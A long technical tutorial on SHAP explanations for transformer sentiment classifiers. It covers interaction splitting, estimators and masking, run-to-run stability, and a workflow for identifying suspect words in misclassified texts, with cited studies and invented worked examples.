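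A method's scores can be consistent and add up to the prediction, yet still differ between words that contribute equally. Van Batenburg (2025) showed this in a bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, with a counterexample that credits words in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. In reading order, the car example gives "steering" −0.2, "feels" 0 and "unpredictable" 1.2, which also add up to 1.0. The method is consistent because each score is a single marginal contribution, which can't fall if none of the word's contributions fall. But in van Batenburg's example, where either of two features earns 1 alone and the pair earns 3, one feature gets 2 and the other gets 1, while Shapley values give each 1.5.

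The uniqueness result is easy to repair. It holds if we add symmetry to the list and apply symmetry and consistency only to features that are present. Van Batenburg also found that the formula printed with the 2017 theorem has the wrong weights, so its scores can fail local accuracy. The formula above is the standard one, which Lundberg and Lee print correctly elsewhere in the 2017 paper.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies to one game at a time. It shows how to divide the payoffs once v(S) is known for every coalition, but v(S) depends on how one hides the other words. Lundberg and Lee state this condition when they say the result holds "for a given simplified input mapping". Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that because so many different games are in use, the uniqueness result gives no reason to prefer any one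 of them. *The Explanation Game* (2019) found that methods with equal claims to uniqueness gave significantly different scores for the same input, even when the scores were calculated exactly.

One of these differences affects whether an unused word can get a score. Suppose "Spielberg" raises a classifier's output but "Steven" has no effect on it. If placeholders hide the missing words, revealing "Steven" changes nothing, so its SHAP value is zero. Lundberg and Lee instead formally define v(S) as the expected output given the visible words. Seeing "Steven" makes the hidden word more likely to be "Spielberg", so the expected output rises and "Steven" gets some of the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrated this effect with a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs. Using expected outputs gave scores to the seven unused inputs, while replacing hidden inputs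 with fixed baseline values gave them zero.

A nonzero score for a word the classifier ignored is a drawback if the goal is to find the words it relied on. Someone who wants to know what information the visible words carry about the prediction might prefer such a score. The theorem provides no basis for choosing between these purposes, so a SHAP value is unique only for a particular model, output and way of hiding words.

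### How SHAP splits an interaction

An interaction is the part of the output that arises only when certain words appear together. Take another invented example, the review "not good", with these logits:

- v(none) = 0
- v(not) = −0.5
- v(good) = 2.0
- v(not, good) = −1.5

If the words acted separately, the full review would score −0.5 + 2.0 = 1.5. It actually scores −1.5, so the interaction is −3.0. SHAP gives half of it to each word:

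φ(not) = −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0

φ(good) = 2.0 − 1.5 = +0.5

"Good" therefore keeps a positive score in a phrase that the classifier correctly labels negative. Averaging over the joining orders gives the same score, because "good" adds 2.0 when it joins first and −1.0 when it joins after "not", for an average of 0.5.

The equal split follows from Shapley's original conditions of efficiency (also called local accuracy), symmetry, a zero share for any player who never changes the payoff, and additivity. Additivity means that when a game is the sum of smaller games, a player's share is the sum of its shares in those games. "Not good" is the sum of three games. In the first, "not" adds −0.5 to the payoff whenever it is visible, and "good" changes nothing and gets zero. In the second, "good" adds 2.0 and "not" gets zero. In the third, the payoff is −3.0 if both words are visible and zero otherwise.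 The words are interchangeable in that game, so by symmetry each gets −1.5.

The same argument works for a text of any length, because any game breaks down into payoffs of this kind. A two-word interaction goes half to each word, a three-word interaction a third to each, and so on:

φ(i) = Σ I(W)/|W|, summed over every group of words W that contains i

Here I(W) is the interaction of the whole group, or the word's own effect if W is a single word. In the car example, "steering" and "unpredictable" have an interaction of 1.0 − (−0.2) − 1.8 = −0.6. SHAP gives each word half of that, which lowers "unpredictable" from 1.8 to 1.5 and "steering" from −0.2 to −0.5. Each word in a longer phrase gets a smaller share of the phrase's interaction. If "just what I needed" added 2.0 to the logit only when all four words were visible, each word would get 0.5, and a single ordinary cue word could easily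 outrank them.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko start from this equal division and prove that it produces the Shapley value. They reason that all the features in an interaction are equally responsible, since it wouldn't exist without any one of them. This is a sensible convention for sharing credit, but it isn't based on grammar. A linguist might say that "not" reverses "good" and should take the whole −3.0, which would give "not" −3.5 and "good" +2.0. Those scores also add up to −1.5. The four payoffs don't show which word did the reversing, so they provide no basis for choosing the linguist's division over the equal one.

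People seem to find the convention natural. Lundberg and Lee asked online participants to divide a sickness score between fever and cough. The score was 5 with either symptom alone but only 2 with both. The interaction is 2 − 5 − 5 = −8, and SHAP splits it equally, so each symptom gets 5 − 4 = 1. Participants' answers agreed with SHAP much better than with two rival methods, but this is a weak test because anyone who treats the symptoms alike and makes the shares add up to 2 will also give each 1. A second task is more informative because the contributions were unequal. Three men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, and the group won $5, a dollar for each question the best scorer got right. SHAP gives them $3, $2 and $0, and it again matched participants' answers better than the rival methods did. Both results suggest that people find SHAP's division plausible, but they don't show how a transformer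 combines words.

Real classifiers learn interactions like the one in "not good". Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, gave a DistilBERT sentiment model the sentence "this movie was not bad", which it labelled positive with 98.2% confidence. Using a method other than SHAP, they measured a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", although "bad" was negative by itself. *Joint Shapley values* (2021), which extends the Shapley value to groups of words, gives a similar example from a small neural network. In a sentence promising that fans of whodunits "won't be disappointed", "disappointed" had a negative score, but its combination with "won't" had a positive one. Ordinary SHAP values divide such interactions among the scores of the individual words, so readers can't see them separately.

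### What happens if you remove the word?

A word's SHAP score is a weighted average of its marginal contributions, only one of which is the effect of hiding that word from the full text. For word i, that effect is v(all words) − v(all words except i). It has a weight of 1/n, or one twentieth in a 20-word review. A score of +1.5 therefore doesn't mean that the logit would be 1.5 lower without the word. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* warns against reading a Shapley value as the effect of removing a feature.

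| Text | Word | SHAP value | Output with the word minus output without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| steering feels unpredictable | steering | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| steering feels unpredictable | unpredictable | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| not good | not | −2.0 | −3.5 |
| not good | good | +0.5 | −1.0 |

The SHAP value of "good" is positive because the word raises the logit a great deal when "not" is hidden. In the review as written, however, "good" lowers the logit, and hiding it would raise the logit from −1.5 to −0.5. A developer who subtracted the SHAP value from the logit to predict the effect of hiding "good" would expect the logit to fall to −2.0.

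In the car review, subtracting 1.5 from 1.0 suggests a logit of −0.5 without "unpredictable", but the actual logit is −0.2. Both values give a negative label, though only running the classifier on the altered text can establish that the label changes.

Removing words one at a time can give a score of zero to words that matter, which is part of the reason Štrumbelj and Kononenko turned to game theory. They consider the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. If only one input is hidden, the answer is still certainly 1, so one-at-a-time removal gives both inputs a score of zero. If both are hidden, and 0 and 1 are equally likely for each, the chance that the answer is 1 is 3/4. Revealing either input first raises that chance by 1/4, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each input's contribution is 1/8, which is its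 Shapley value. A review that contains both "superb" and "masterpiece" may work the same way if either word alone is enough for a confident prediction.

A word's SHAP value also depends on the words around it. In the invented example, "good" would score +2.0 as a one-word review, but it scores +0.5 in "not good" from the same classifier. In the film review with a base value of −2.17 on SHAP's *text plot* page, "But" has the highest score, +2.49, just ahead of "lovable" and "impressive". It comes right after the complaint "Many of the jokes fall flat" and introduces the praise. In another favourable review, "is also" scores +1.60, while "superb", the next word, scores only +0.72. The library scored some phrases as single units to save computation, so these figures are approximate, but the higher score doesn't mean that "is also" is a stronger compliment than "superb".

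## How are SHAP values computed for a transformer, and how stable are they?

Computing exact SHAP values requires running the classifier once for every coalition of tokens, and a text of n tokens has 2^n coalitions. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran a BERT sentiment classifier on about 60 partly hidden reviews a second. At that speed, a 20-token sentence would take almost five hours and a 30-token sentence about seven months, so software estimates the values instead.

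### Sampling the joining orders

Permutation sampling reveals the tokens one at a time, as the exact calculation does, but averages each token's contribution over a few random orders instead of every possible order.

The SHAP library's version runs each order forwards and then backwards. In the car review "steering feels unpredictable", revealing the words in reading order changes the logit by −0.2, 0 and 1.2. In the reverse order, "steering" contributes −0.8, "feels" 0 and "unpredictable" 1.8. Averaging just these two of the six possible orders gives −0.5, 0 and 1.5, which are the exact SHAP values.

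According to SHAP's documentation, one forward and one backward pass through an ordering of the words gives exact values when words interact only in pairs. Each word in a pair is added second in one of the two passes, so it gets half of the interaction. Interactions among more words require averaging over more orderings. Suppose "just what I needed" adds 2.0 to the logit only when all four words are visible. The last of the four to appear then gets the whole 2.0, so averaging the two passes gives two of the words 1.0 each and the other two nothing, although the exact values are 0.5 each. Averaging over more orderings reduces this error slowly, because halving the random error takes about four times as many orderings.

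A cycle over n tokens takes 2(n + 1) runs of the classifier, or 402 for a 200-token review. Even after one cycle, the scores add up exactly to the output minus the base value, as SHAP's *Permutation explainer* notes, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates all the scores at once by linear regression. It looks for the scores φ(i) that best predict the payoffs by simple addition, which means minimising

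Σ w(S) × [v(S) − v(none) − Σ φ(i) for the words i in S]²

under the condition that all the scores together add up to v(all) − v(none). The weight of a coalition is the Shapley kernel:

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and every coalition included, the regression returns the Shapley values. In the car review, the six coalitions between "none" and "all" each have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is again −0.5, 0 and 1.5. The fit isn't perfect, because adding up separate word effects can't reproduce an interaction between words. For "unpredictable" alone, it predicts a logit of 1.5, but the classifier gives 1.8.

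In a 20-word text, a coalition with one visible word has a weight of 1/20, and one with ten visible words has a weight of about one in a million. Nearly 30% of the total weight falls on just 40 coalitions, those with a single word visible or a single word hidden. Many programs make sure to include such very small and very large coalitions. Many also evaluate each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the words it leaves out. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) explain in *ShapleyOG* that this pairing makes sense because Shapley values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(complement of S). Pairing doesn't always help, because each pair takes two runs. *Adalina* (2026) gives a condition under which pairing reduces the error of its own estimator, and shows that pairing can increase the error when the condition fails.

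### The library's default for text

For text, the SHAP library normally uses neither of these methods. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, the default for text and images is the partition method, which first arranges neighbouring tokens in a tree. Tokens combine into short phrases, phrases into longer stretches, and those into the whole text. The method then works down from the top:

1. Split the text into its two main branches, A and B, and run the classifier with only A visible and with only B visible.
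2. Credit A with the average of v(A) − v(none) and v(all) − v(B). B gets the rest.
3. Split A into its own two branches and divide A's credit between them in the same way, once with all of B hidden and once with all of B visible. Average the two results, then do the same for B.
4. Continue until every branch is a single token or the budget of runs is used up.

The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped players. They average only over the orders in which each group's members join consecutively. With a balanced tree, the number of model runs grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens, so 20 tokens need about 400 runs instead of a million.

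The tree makes no difference to the car review, because Owen and Shapley values split a two-word interaction equally. They can differ on longer phrases, where the word with the largest effect can depend on how the software groups the tokens. Suppose "not very good" lowers the logit by 3.0 only when all three words are visible. The Shapley value of each word is −1.0. If the tree joins "very" and "good" first, the Owen values are −1.5 for "not" and −0.75 for each of the other two. If it joins "not" and "very" first, "good" gets the −1.5.

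The limit on model runs has a more visible effect. SHAP's *_partition.py* allows 500 runs by default, but a 200-token review would need about 40,000. The method splits the branches with the largest effects first, and when it reaches the limit, it divides the credit of each unsplit group evenly among its tokens.

A programmer's debugging notes in Chinese, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, show DistilBERT's SHAP values for "What a great movie! if you have no taste." "Great" and "movie" each got +3.89 because the method stopped before separating them, and each of the six tokens after the exclamation mark got −0.17. A developer could easily mistake "movie" for a strong cue word. Equal values on neighbouring tokens are a sign that the limit on model evaluations was too low.

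### How should the software hide a word?

All three methods need to hide words, and how they do it can matter more than the choice of estimator. SHAP's text masker replaces a hidden token with the tokenizer's mask token, or with an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none. It can also replace a whole run of hidden tokens with a single placeholder.

SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* compares two masking settings on "I like this movie.", for which DistilBERT's logit is 5.16. Replacing "like" and "this" with a mask token each lowers the logit by 4.56, to 0.60. Replacing both words with a single ellipsis lowers it by only 0.94, to 4.22.

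None of the usual ways to remove words from a text is neutral. Deleting them closes the gap and can create a new sentence, as when "not good" becomes "good". BERT's inputs include the mask token during pre-training but not during fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues used the padding token, which normally fills the space after a short text and doesn't appear in the middle of one.

Lundberg and Lee's formal definition uses the expected output given the visible words, E[f(x) | x_S], instead of a placeholder. If the word after "steering feels" is hidden, this means averaging the classifier's output over possible endings ("precise", "heavy", "vague"), weighted by their probability. They then simplify the calculation with two assumptions. If the features are independent, one can fill in the hidden ones without regard to the visible ones. If the model is also linear, one can run it once with every hidden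 feature at its average value. Neither assumption suits language, and there is no average word, so the text masker replaces hidden words with a fixed placeholder. According to its documentation, it produces one masked text per coalition, with "no expectation averaging".

Masked texts also differ from the reviews a classifier learned from, because the average coalition in a random joining order hides half of the words. Fine-tuning doesn't train the network to handle such texts, so part of the change in output may be a reaction to the gaps rather than to the missing words. A language model could fill the gaps with likely words instead. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) reports that filling gaps with BERT made Anchors, another explanation method, ten times slower with no significant advantage, and that the sentences were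 often still meaningless.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning the replacement values, or baselines, from the model itself. Its premise is that hiding an input should remove every interaction it takes part in and create no new ones. In one example, a model outputs (x − 2)(y − 3), with x = 3 and y = 4. If x = 2 and y = 3 stand for "absent", the output is zero unless both inputs are present, and each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. If 1 stands for "absent" for both inputs, the output is 2 with neither input present, −2 with x alone, −1 with y alone and 1 with both. The Shapley values are then −1 for x and 0 for y, although neither the model nor the input has changed.

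A bad baseline leaves fragments of a large interaction, which look like separate effects of single inputs or small groups. Ren and colleagues therefore look for baselines that minimise the effects of single inputs and small groups. On 20 small colour photographs, they measured how much interaction remained or newly appeared after masking, relative to the original image. The ratio was 0.66 with a baseline of zeros, 0.40 with values drawn from a conditional distribution and 0.12 with learned baselines.

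The criterion assumes that the simplest description of a model is the right one, and the measure evaluates the method on the same property it optimises. The experiments used images, tables and artificial functions, so they don't show how well the idea works for words. The idea does suggest a modest check for text, which is that a placeholder is probably a poor choice if it gives many neutral words large individual scores.

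### Logits, probabilities and pieces of words

The choice between logit and probability can change which words stand out. The SHAP notebook explains one favourable film review both ways. The review includes the line "it is to good TV sci-fi as Babylon 5 is to Star Trek" about a series, and uses "good" again later. On the probability scale, the later "good" gets 0.268 and the phrase "it is to good" gets only 0.102 in total. On the logit scale, they get nearly equal values, 1.422 and 1.448. Some of the difference may come from the partition method, which uses its limited number of model evaluations where the changes are largest and so forms different groups on each scale.

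Logits are the better default for studying errors because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, but a developer can't assume that the software uses logits. The same basic command explained logits in the older version of the library used for the debugging notes, but it explained probabilities in the notebook, where the user has to request logits.

When a tokenizer splits a word, adding up the scores of its pieces preserves the total but can give the word a different score than hiding it as a whole would. Suppose "lackluster" is split into "lack" and "luster", and the logit falls by 3.0 only when both pieces and "performances" are visible. Each of the three tokens gets −1.0, so "lackluster" gets −2.0 by addition. If the software treats "lackluster" as one player, the word gets −1.5. The partition method avoids this discrepancy when the pieces form their own branch of the tree, because SHAP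 credits the branch as a unit before dividing the credit between them.

### Do two runs agree?

Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP choose coalitions at random, so a different random seed can produce different scores. To measure this variation, Yang and colleagues used five seeds to estimate scores for the tokens in 500 Yelp reviews, with a BERT classifier fine-tuned on Yelp. They compared the token rankings from different seeds using rank correlation, which is 1 when two runs put the tokens in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

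| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Tokens shared by two top fives | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.92 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.47 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.40 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.29 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.72 |

With 200 coalitions, a typical setting in earlier research, two runs of KernelSHAP agreed on only about one of the top five tokens. A developer who ran it once at this setting could have blamed an error on a word that the next run would rank far lower.

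Permutation sampling looks much better on rank correlation, but it used far more runs of the classifier. Each of its 25 orders goes through the whole text, which takes 3,750 runs for a 150-token review. Rank correlation also counts every token, including the many with scores near zero, whose order hardly matters. For the top five tokens, KernelSHAP with 8,000 coalitions was slightly more stable than permutation sampling and took a third less time, but more than one of the five still typically changed from run to run.

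SHAP scores can be numerically close between runs even when their rankings differ greatly. With 25 coalitions, the mean squared difference between two sets of KernelSHAP scores rounded to 0.00, but the rankings were almost unrelated. Yang and colleagues warn against judging stability by mean squared difference alone.

The rankings are less stable for longer texts, and the drop was already marked at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can have a large effect on the label, and that the number of possible phrases grows quickly with length, so a fixed sample misses more of the ones that matter. KernelSHAP's regression also has one unknown score per token, so 200 coalitions give it ten observations for each unknown in a 20-token sentence but only one in a 200-token review.

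The partition method's scores hardly vary between runs, because its code uses random numbers only to break ties. When Lopardo and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same reviews, it picked the same words every time for RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They attribute this to an exhaustive search on short texts, but the result was the same on IMDB reviews, which are too long to search exhaustively. If they used the partition method, which is the library's default for text, its fixed tree is a likelier explanation. The tree produces the same approximations on every run, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

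### Faster estimates

Yang and colleagues also tried to avoid sampling for each new text. They computed scores for thousands of reviews by permutation sampling, then trained a second BERT to predict those scores from the text. This is called amortisation, because the computation in the first step is spread over all later explanations. The trained model takes less than 0.05 seconds per review. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with those from permutation sampling, compared with 0.24 for KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions and 0.70 with 8,000.

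About 5,000 reviews were enough for good results, but at 184 seconds each, the initial scoring takes more than ten days on one processor. The developer has to repeat it for each classifier.

An amortised model always returns the same scores for the same text, but the scores from two copies trained from different random starting points had a rank correlation of only 0.76. The method works because many reviews have similar important words, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss rare ones. This is a serious drawback for error analysis, because the word behind an error may well be an unusual name. The researchers suggest refining the predictions with a few sampled orders. Five orders raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.71, but five orders without the amortised model reached 0.69.

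Long reviews remain difficult for newer methods. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values almost exactly for models whose output is built from products with one factor per feature, but a fine-tuned transformer doesn't have this form. Its comparison with the older estimators left out IMDB because reliable scores for such long reviews would have needed far more than 1,000 samples per text. *ShapleyOG* applies to more models. It fits a statistical model to the payoffs seen so far and uses it to choose the most informative coalitions to try next. Rundel and colleagues found that it beats methods with a fixed sampling plan, given the same total time, when a single run takes about a tenth of a second or more and a few thousand runs are enough. The BERT classifier in the Yelp study was about six times faster than that, so running it more often may be a better use of the time.

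### What to report

To reproduce a SHAP score, a reader needs to know the settings that can change it, as well as the name of the method. This invented entry covers those settings.

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier and software | DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, with the versions of the model and the SHAP library |
| Estimator and budget | Permutation sampling, 50 orders forwards and backwards |
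| Output | Logit for "positive" |
| Hiding words | One mask token for each hidden token |
| Unit | Token scores added up into words |
| Base value | −0.25 for this review |
| Repeats | Five seeds, with four of the top five words shared on average |

Changing the seed is a weak stability check for the partition method. Raising the number of model evaluations until neighbouring words no longer share a score is more useful. Trying a second placeholder is also useful with any of the methods. If replacing the mask token with an ellipsis changes the top word in a misclassified review from "unpredictable" to "steering", the developer can't yet treat either word as the likely cause of the error.

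## How do you get from misclassified texts to suspect words?

A suspect word is one that attribution has flagged in misclassified texts but that no test has yet confirmed as a cause of the errors. To find suspects, a developer runs SHAP on many misclassified texts, averages each word's scores, and checks whether texts containing the word are misclassified more often than similar texts without it. A single review is not enough, because its highest-scoring word can change with the placeholder used for masked words, the estimator or the random seed.

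### Collecting and sorting the errors

The errors should come from held-out texts, which are labelled texts not used in training. A network can memorise the labels of its training texts, which hides the errors a spurious cue would otherwise cause. It also helps to split the held-out texts in two, look for suspect words in one half and check them in the other. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does something similar in its automatic search for misleading text features, keeping a feature only if its correlation with a label appears again in a second part of the data.

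The next step is to sort the errors by confusion, meaning the combination of human label and predicted label. The words that make negative reviews look positive seldom cause the opposite error, so each confusion needs its own list.

Rahman, Rabbi and Rashid (2026) sorted errors this way in *Two-Stage Bengali Sentiment Classification*. They fine-tuned BanglaBERT, a BERT-like model for Bengali, on synthetic texts in three classes, then analysed 124 errors from a test set of 4,422 texts.

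| Human label | Test texts | Errors | Error rate | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,100 | 77 | 7.0% | 49 positive, 28 negative |
| Positive | 1,745 | 34 | 1.9% | 34 neutral |
| Negative | 1,577 | 13 | 0.8% | neutral or positive |

Neutral texts made up a quarter of the test set but 62.1% of the errors. A developer would probably start with the 49 neutral texts that the classifier labeled positive and look for the words that led to that label.

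Error rates matter as well as counts. In a harmful-content study, which is not about sentiment, the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of the 3,684 harmless test comments and missed 38% of the 316 toxic ones. *Beyond Accuracy*, the paper on that study, reports these errors as 118 false positives and 120 false negatives, and concludes that the classifier favors neither type of error.

Some of the collected errors will be mistakes in the labels. In *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on one set of Amazon product reviews and two sets of film reviews. From each set they sampled 60 texts that all their BERT-based classifiers had misclassified, and four people judged each text. The judges blamed the label for about a third of the Amazon errors, and for 16.7% and 6.7% of the errors in the two film sets. One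 Amazon review labelled positive was "Rope completely broke off after a couple of months". These shares are probably higher than among ordinary errors, because a wrong label can easily make every classifier fail at once.

If a text like this stays in the collection, SHAP will probably show that "broke" pushed the prediction towards "negative", and the developer will list "broke" as a suspect even though that push was correct.

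The classifier's confidence doesn't show whether the label or the prediction is wrong. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) used their best phishing-email classifier to audit the datasets. Its prediction differed from the label with more than 91% confidence for 9,834 of 54,743 emails. Some of these were obvious scams labeled "legitimate". But Rahman and colleagues' classifier was more than 90% confident in 110 of its 124 errors, so a confident prediction that differs from the label may also be an ordinary mistake.

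A person has to reread the texts, preferably without seeing the predicted label. They should also reread some texts that the model appears to have classified correctly, because a wrong label that matches a wrong prediction hides the error.

### Explaining the wrong choice

Every error involves two labels, the one the classifier chose and the one a person gave. The most useful number to explain is the margin between their logits:

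margin = logit(predicted label) − logit(human label)

The margin is positive in every error, so a word with a positive score pushed the classifier towards the error, whatever the labels. With only two labels, the margin is the logit for "positive" from the earlier examples, with its sign reversed if the classifier labelled a positive review negative.

With three labels, explaining the predicted label alone can point to the wrong word. Suppose a classifier reads the neutral announcement "The new model ships on Friday" as positive, and two of its words have these invented scores:

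| Word | Score for "positive" | Score for "neutral" | Score for the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ships | +1.0 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| new | +0.9 | −0.4 | +1.3 |

"Ships" has the highest score for "positive", but it supports "neutral" slightly more, so it didn't help cause the error, whereas "new" did. The last column is the difference between the other two because Shapley values are additive, provided that the software hides words the same way for both labels. A developer who has only probabilities can explain log(p(predicted)/p(human label)), which equals the margin.

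*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to mistakes by language models, using an attribution method other than SHAP. It explains the logit difference between a wrong token and a correct alternative, which removes whatever supports both tokens equally. Only 17.0% to 40.7% of failures, depending on the benchmark, gave a clean pair of tokens, because suitable alternatives were hard to find. A sentiment classifier avoids this problem because the human label is the correct alternative.

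Tan and colleagues also left out pairs with a logit difference of 1 or less, partly because running a model at lower numerical precision could shift the difference by about 0.5. Small margins also complicate error analysis. If the margin is 0.1, half a dozen words may each have a larger score, and any of them could have caused the error. Even in the failures the researchers kept, the scores were only sometimes informative.

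### From token scores to a list of words

You have to merge the scores for pieces of words before you can compare words across texts. In *Explaining News Bias Detection*, Ghosh (2025) did this for two transformers that label news sentences as biased or unbiased, a task related to sentiment classification. Ghosh added up the scores of each word's tokens, using the tokenizer's markers to find where words begin. Some words still came out joined, such as "tuesdayquoting", so the software also split words after common endings such as "day" and "ing". A rule like this could split "daylight" into "day" and "light", so it is worth checking the merged list for fragments.

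The developer also has to decide which forms count as the same word. Combining "claims", "claimed" and "claiming" gives more occurrences to average, but it can mix uses that the classifier treats differently.

For each confusion, the developer can then add up a word's scores within each misclassified text and average the totals over the texts that contain the word, so a review that repeats the word five times counts as one text in the average.

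The average should keep the signs of the scores. Ghosh ranked words by their average absolute score, which measures how strongly a word affects the output but not in which direction. In one model's false positives (unbiased sentences flagged as biased), the top four words were "illegal", "said", "tuesday" and "could". Only "illegal" pushed towards "biased". The other three pushed towards the correct label, so they shouldn't be treated as suspects despite their high rank.

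Absolute scores are useful alongside signed ones. If a word scores +2 in half of the texts and −2 in the other half, its signed average is zero and its absolute average is 2. This suggests that the word is an ambiguous cue, and the developer should read the texts before dropping it from the list of suspect words.

The way scores are combined across texts affects which words rank highest. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, note that sums favour common words, because small random scores add up, while averages favour rare words, because one high score is enough. They demonstrated both effects with Anchors, which marks a word as important or not instead of giving it a numeric score. For a classifier that separated genuine toy reviews from spam, a ranking based on counts put "it", "the" and "to" among the ten most important words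 for genuine reviews. A ranking based on averages ranked "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths" highly.

Their own ranking compares two shares. In its standard setting, a word's score before smoothing is:

score = 2 × (share of all important occurrences) − (share of all other occurrences)

A word that accounts for 3% of the important occurrences and 1% of the others scores 0.05. If "the" accounts for 3% and 6%, it scores zero. For the toy reviews, this ranking brought up "disappointment", "broke" and "waste".

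Mor and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, which is to average the scores but ignore words that occur fewer than five times. Five is a low threshold for SHAP scores. If a word's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 across texts, the standard error of an average over five texts is 1/√5, or about 0.45, so an average of +0.5 could easily be chance. With 25 texts, the standard error falls to 0.2.

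Mor and colleagues also removed very common function words to save time. This is risky for sentiment analysis because many standard lists of these words include "not" and "but". When the researchers left function words in, both words were in the top ten for genuine toy reviews.

### Does the word come with extra errors?

A high average SHAP score in the errors isn't enough to make a word a suspect. The scores in a text add up to the model's output minus the base value. False positives have a high output by definition, so their words tend to have higher scores than the words in correctly labelled negative reviews. Almost any mildly positive word will look more suspicious in the errors for this reason alone.

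A word may also affect the prediction just as strongly in texts that the classifier gets right. In this invented example, a developer studies negative film reviews that a classifier labeled positive. For each word, the developer compares the negative reviews that contain it with an equal number of similar negative reviews that don't.

| Word | Average score in false positives | Average score in true positives | Errors in negative reviews with the word | Errors in similar negative reviews without it |
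|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | +1.6 | +1.7 | 24 of 300 (8%) | 24 of 300 (8%) |
| Spielberg | +0.9 | +0.8 | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| supposedly | +0.1 | 0.0 | 18 of 60 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |

"Great" has the highest average score and appears in as many errors as "Spielberg". But the classifier misclassifies negative reviews with "great" no more often than those without it, presumably because other words usually outweigh it. The word also helps the classifier recognise positive reviews, so reducing its influence might cause more errors than it prevents.

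"Supposedly" has the opposite pattern. The model misclassifies reviews containing it three times as often, but the word's score is close to zero. The errors are more likely to come from something that often accompanies the word, such as sarcasm.

"Spielberg" is the best suspect of the three, because it pushes towards the wrong label and comes with extra errors. To check whether the difference between 30% and 10% could be chance, the developer can divide it by its standard error. The error rate for all 160 reviews together is 20%, so:

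z = (0.30 − 0.10) / sqrt(0.20 × 0.80 × (1/80 + 1/80)) = 0.20/0.063 ≈ 3.2

If the developer tested 50 harmless words this way, there would be about a 4% chance that at least one reached a z this high. The developer can then retest the words that pass on the other half of the held-out texts.

Ravuru and Srivastava use nearly the same comparison. They take texts that contain a feature but don't have the label it suggests, and measure how often the model predicts that label anyway. They then compare this rate with the rate for texts without the feature.

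The choice of comparison texts is the weak point. Negative reviews of Spielberg's films may praise the camerawork more than other negative reviews do, and the praise could cause the extra errors. Choosing comparison reviews of similar length, with a similar number of favourable words, reduces this problem but can't remove it. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the comparison as a screening step. Only editing the texts can show whether a word is the cause. When they edited texts from SST-2 and IMDB, they confirmed none of the 13 word features they could test, although all 13 were strongly correlated with a label.

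### Reading the contexts

The developer next reads each occurrence of a suspect with the words around it and sorts the occurrences by sense, target and tone. Suppose "cheap" appears in 100 positive laptop reviews, and the classifier reads 16 of them as negative. These invented counts separate the senses:

| Use of "cheap" | Positive reviews | Read as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Inexpensive ("surprisingly cheap for this much memory") | 60 | 14 (23%) |
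| Shoddy, but negated ("doesn't feel cheap") | 40 | 2 (5%) |

The classifier handles the negated criticism fairly well. The suspect word is therefore "cheap" in the sense of "inexpensive", so the developer knows what sort of sentence to test.

Context can also explain why an odd-looking word is in a list. "Hand" was the top word for positive sentiment in Mor and colleagues' analysis of tweets about the coronavirus, mostly because people were writing about hand sanitiser. "Thought" was a strong sign of a genuine toy review because buyers typically used it to say a product was not what they had expected.

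Sometimes the context shows that no single word caused the error. De Andrade and colleagues sorted classification errors by cause, and their categories make a useful checklist for reading misclassified texts. In the Amazon reviews, the most common cause was ambivalence, at 30%, where a review contains both praise and criticism and neither dominates. Suspect words are most likely to turn up in errors where the text had clear cues but the model still got it wrong. These made up 25% of the Amazon errors, and 26.7% and 36.7% in the two film sets.

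Even these errors often depended on a construction. One film reviewer complained that the director "should have followed the runaway success of his first film" with something different. The words "should have" make the sentence a criticism, though SHAP might well give "success" a high score. Another called a film "just too original to be ignored", and the judges thought "too", which often signals a complaint, might have misled the model. Comparisons and contrasts accounted for more than half of the Amazon errors in this group, though the group had only 14 reviews.

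The four judges reached a consensus on the cause in 81.2% of cases, but the standard was lenient, since two matching votes were enough if the other two judges disagreed with each other. A developer working alone can expect some of the sorting to be debatable.

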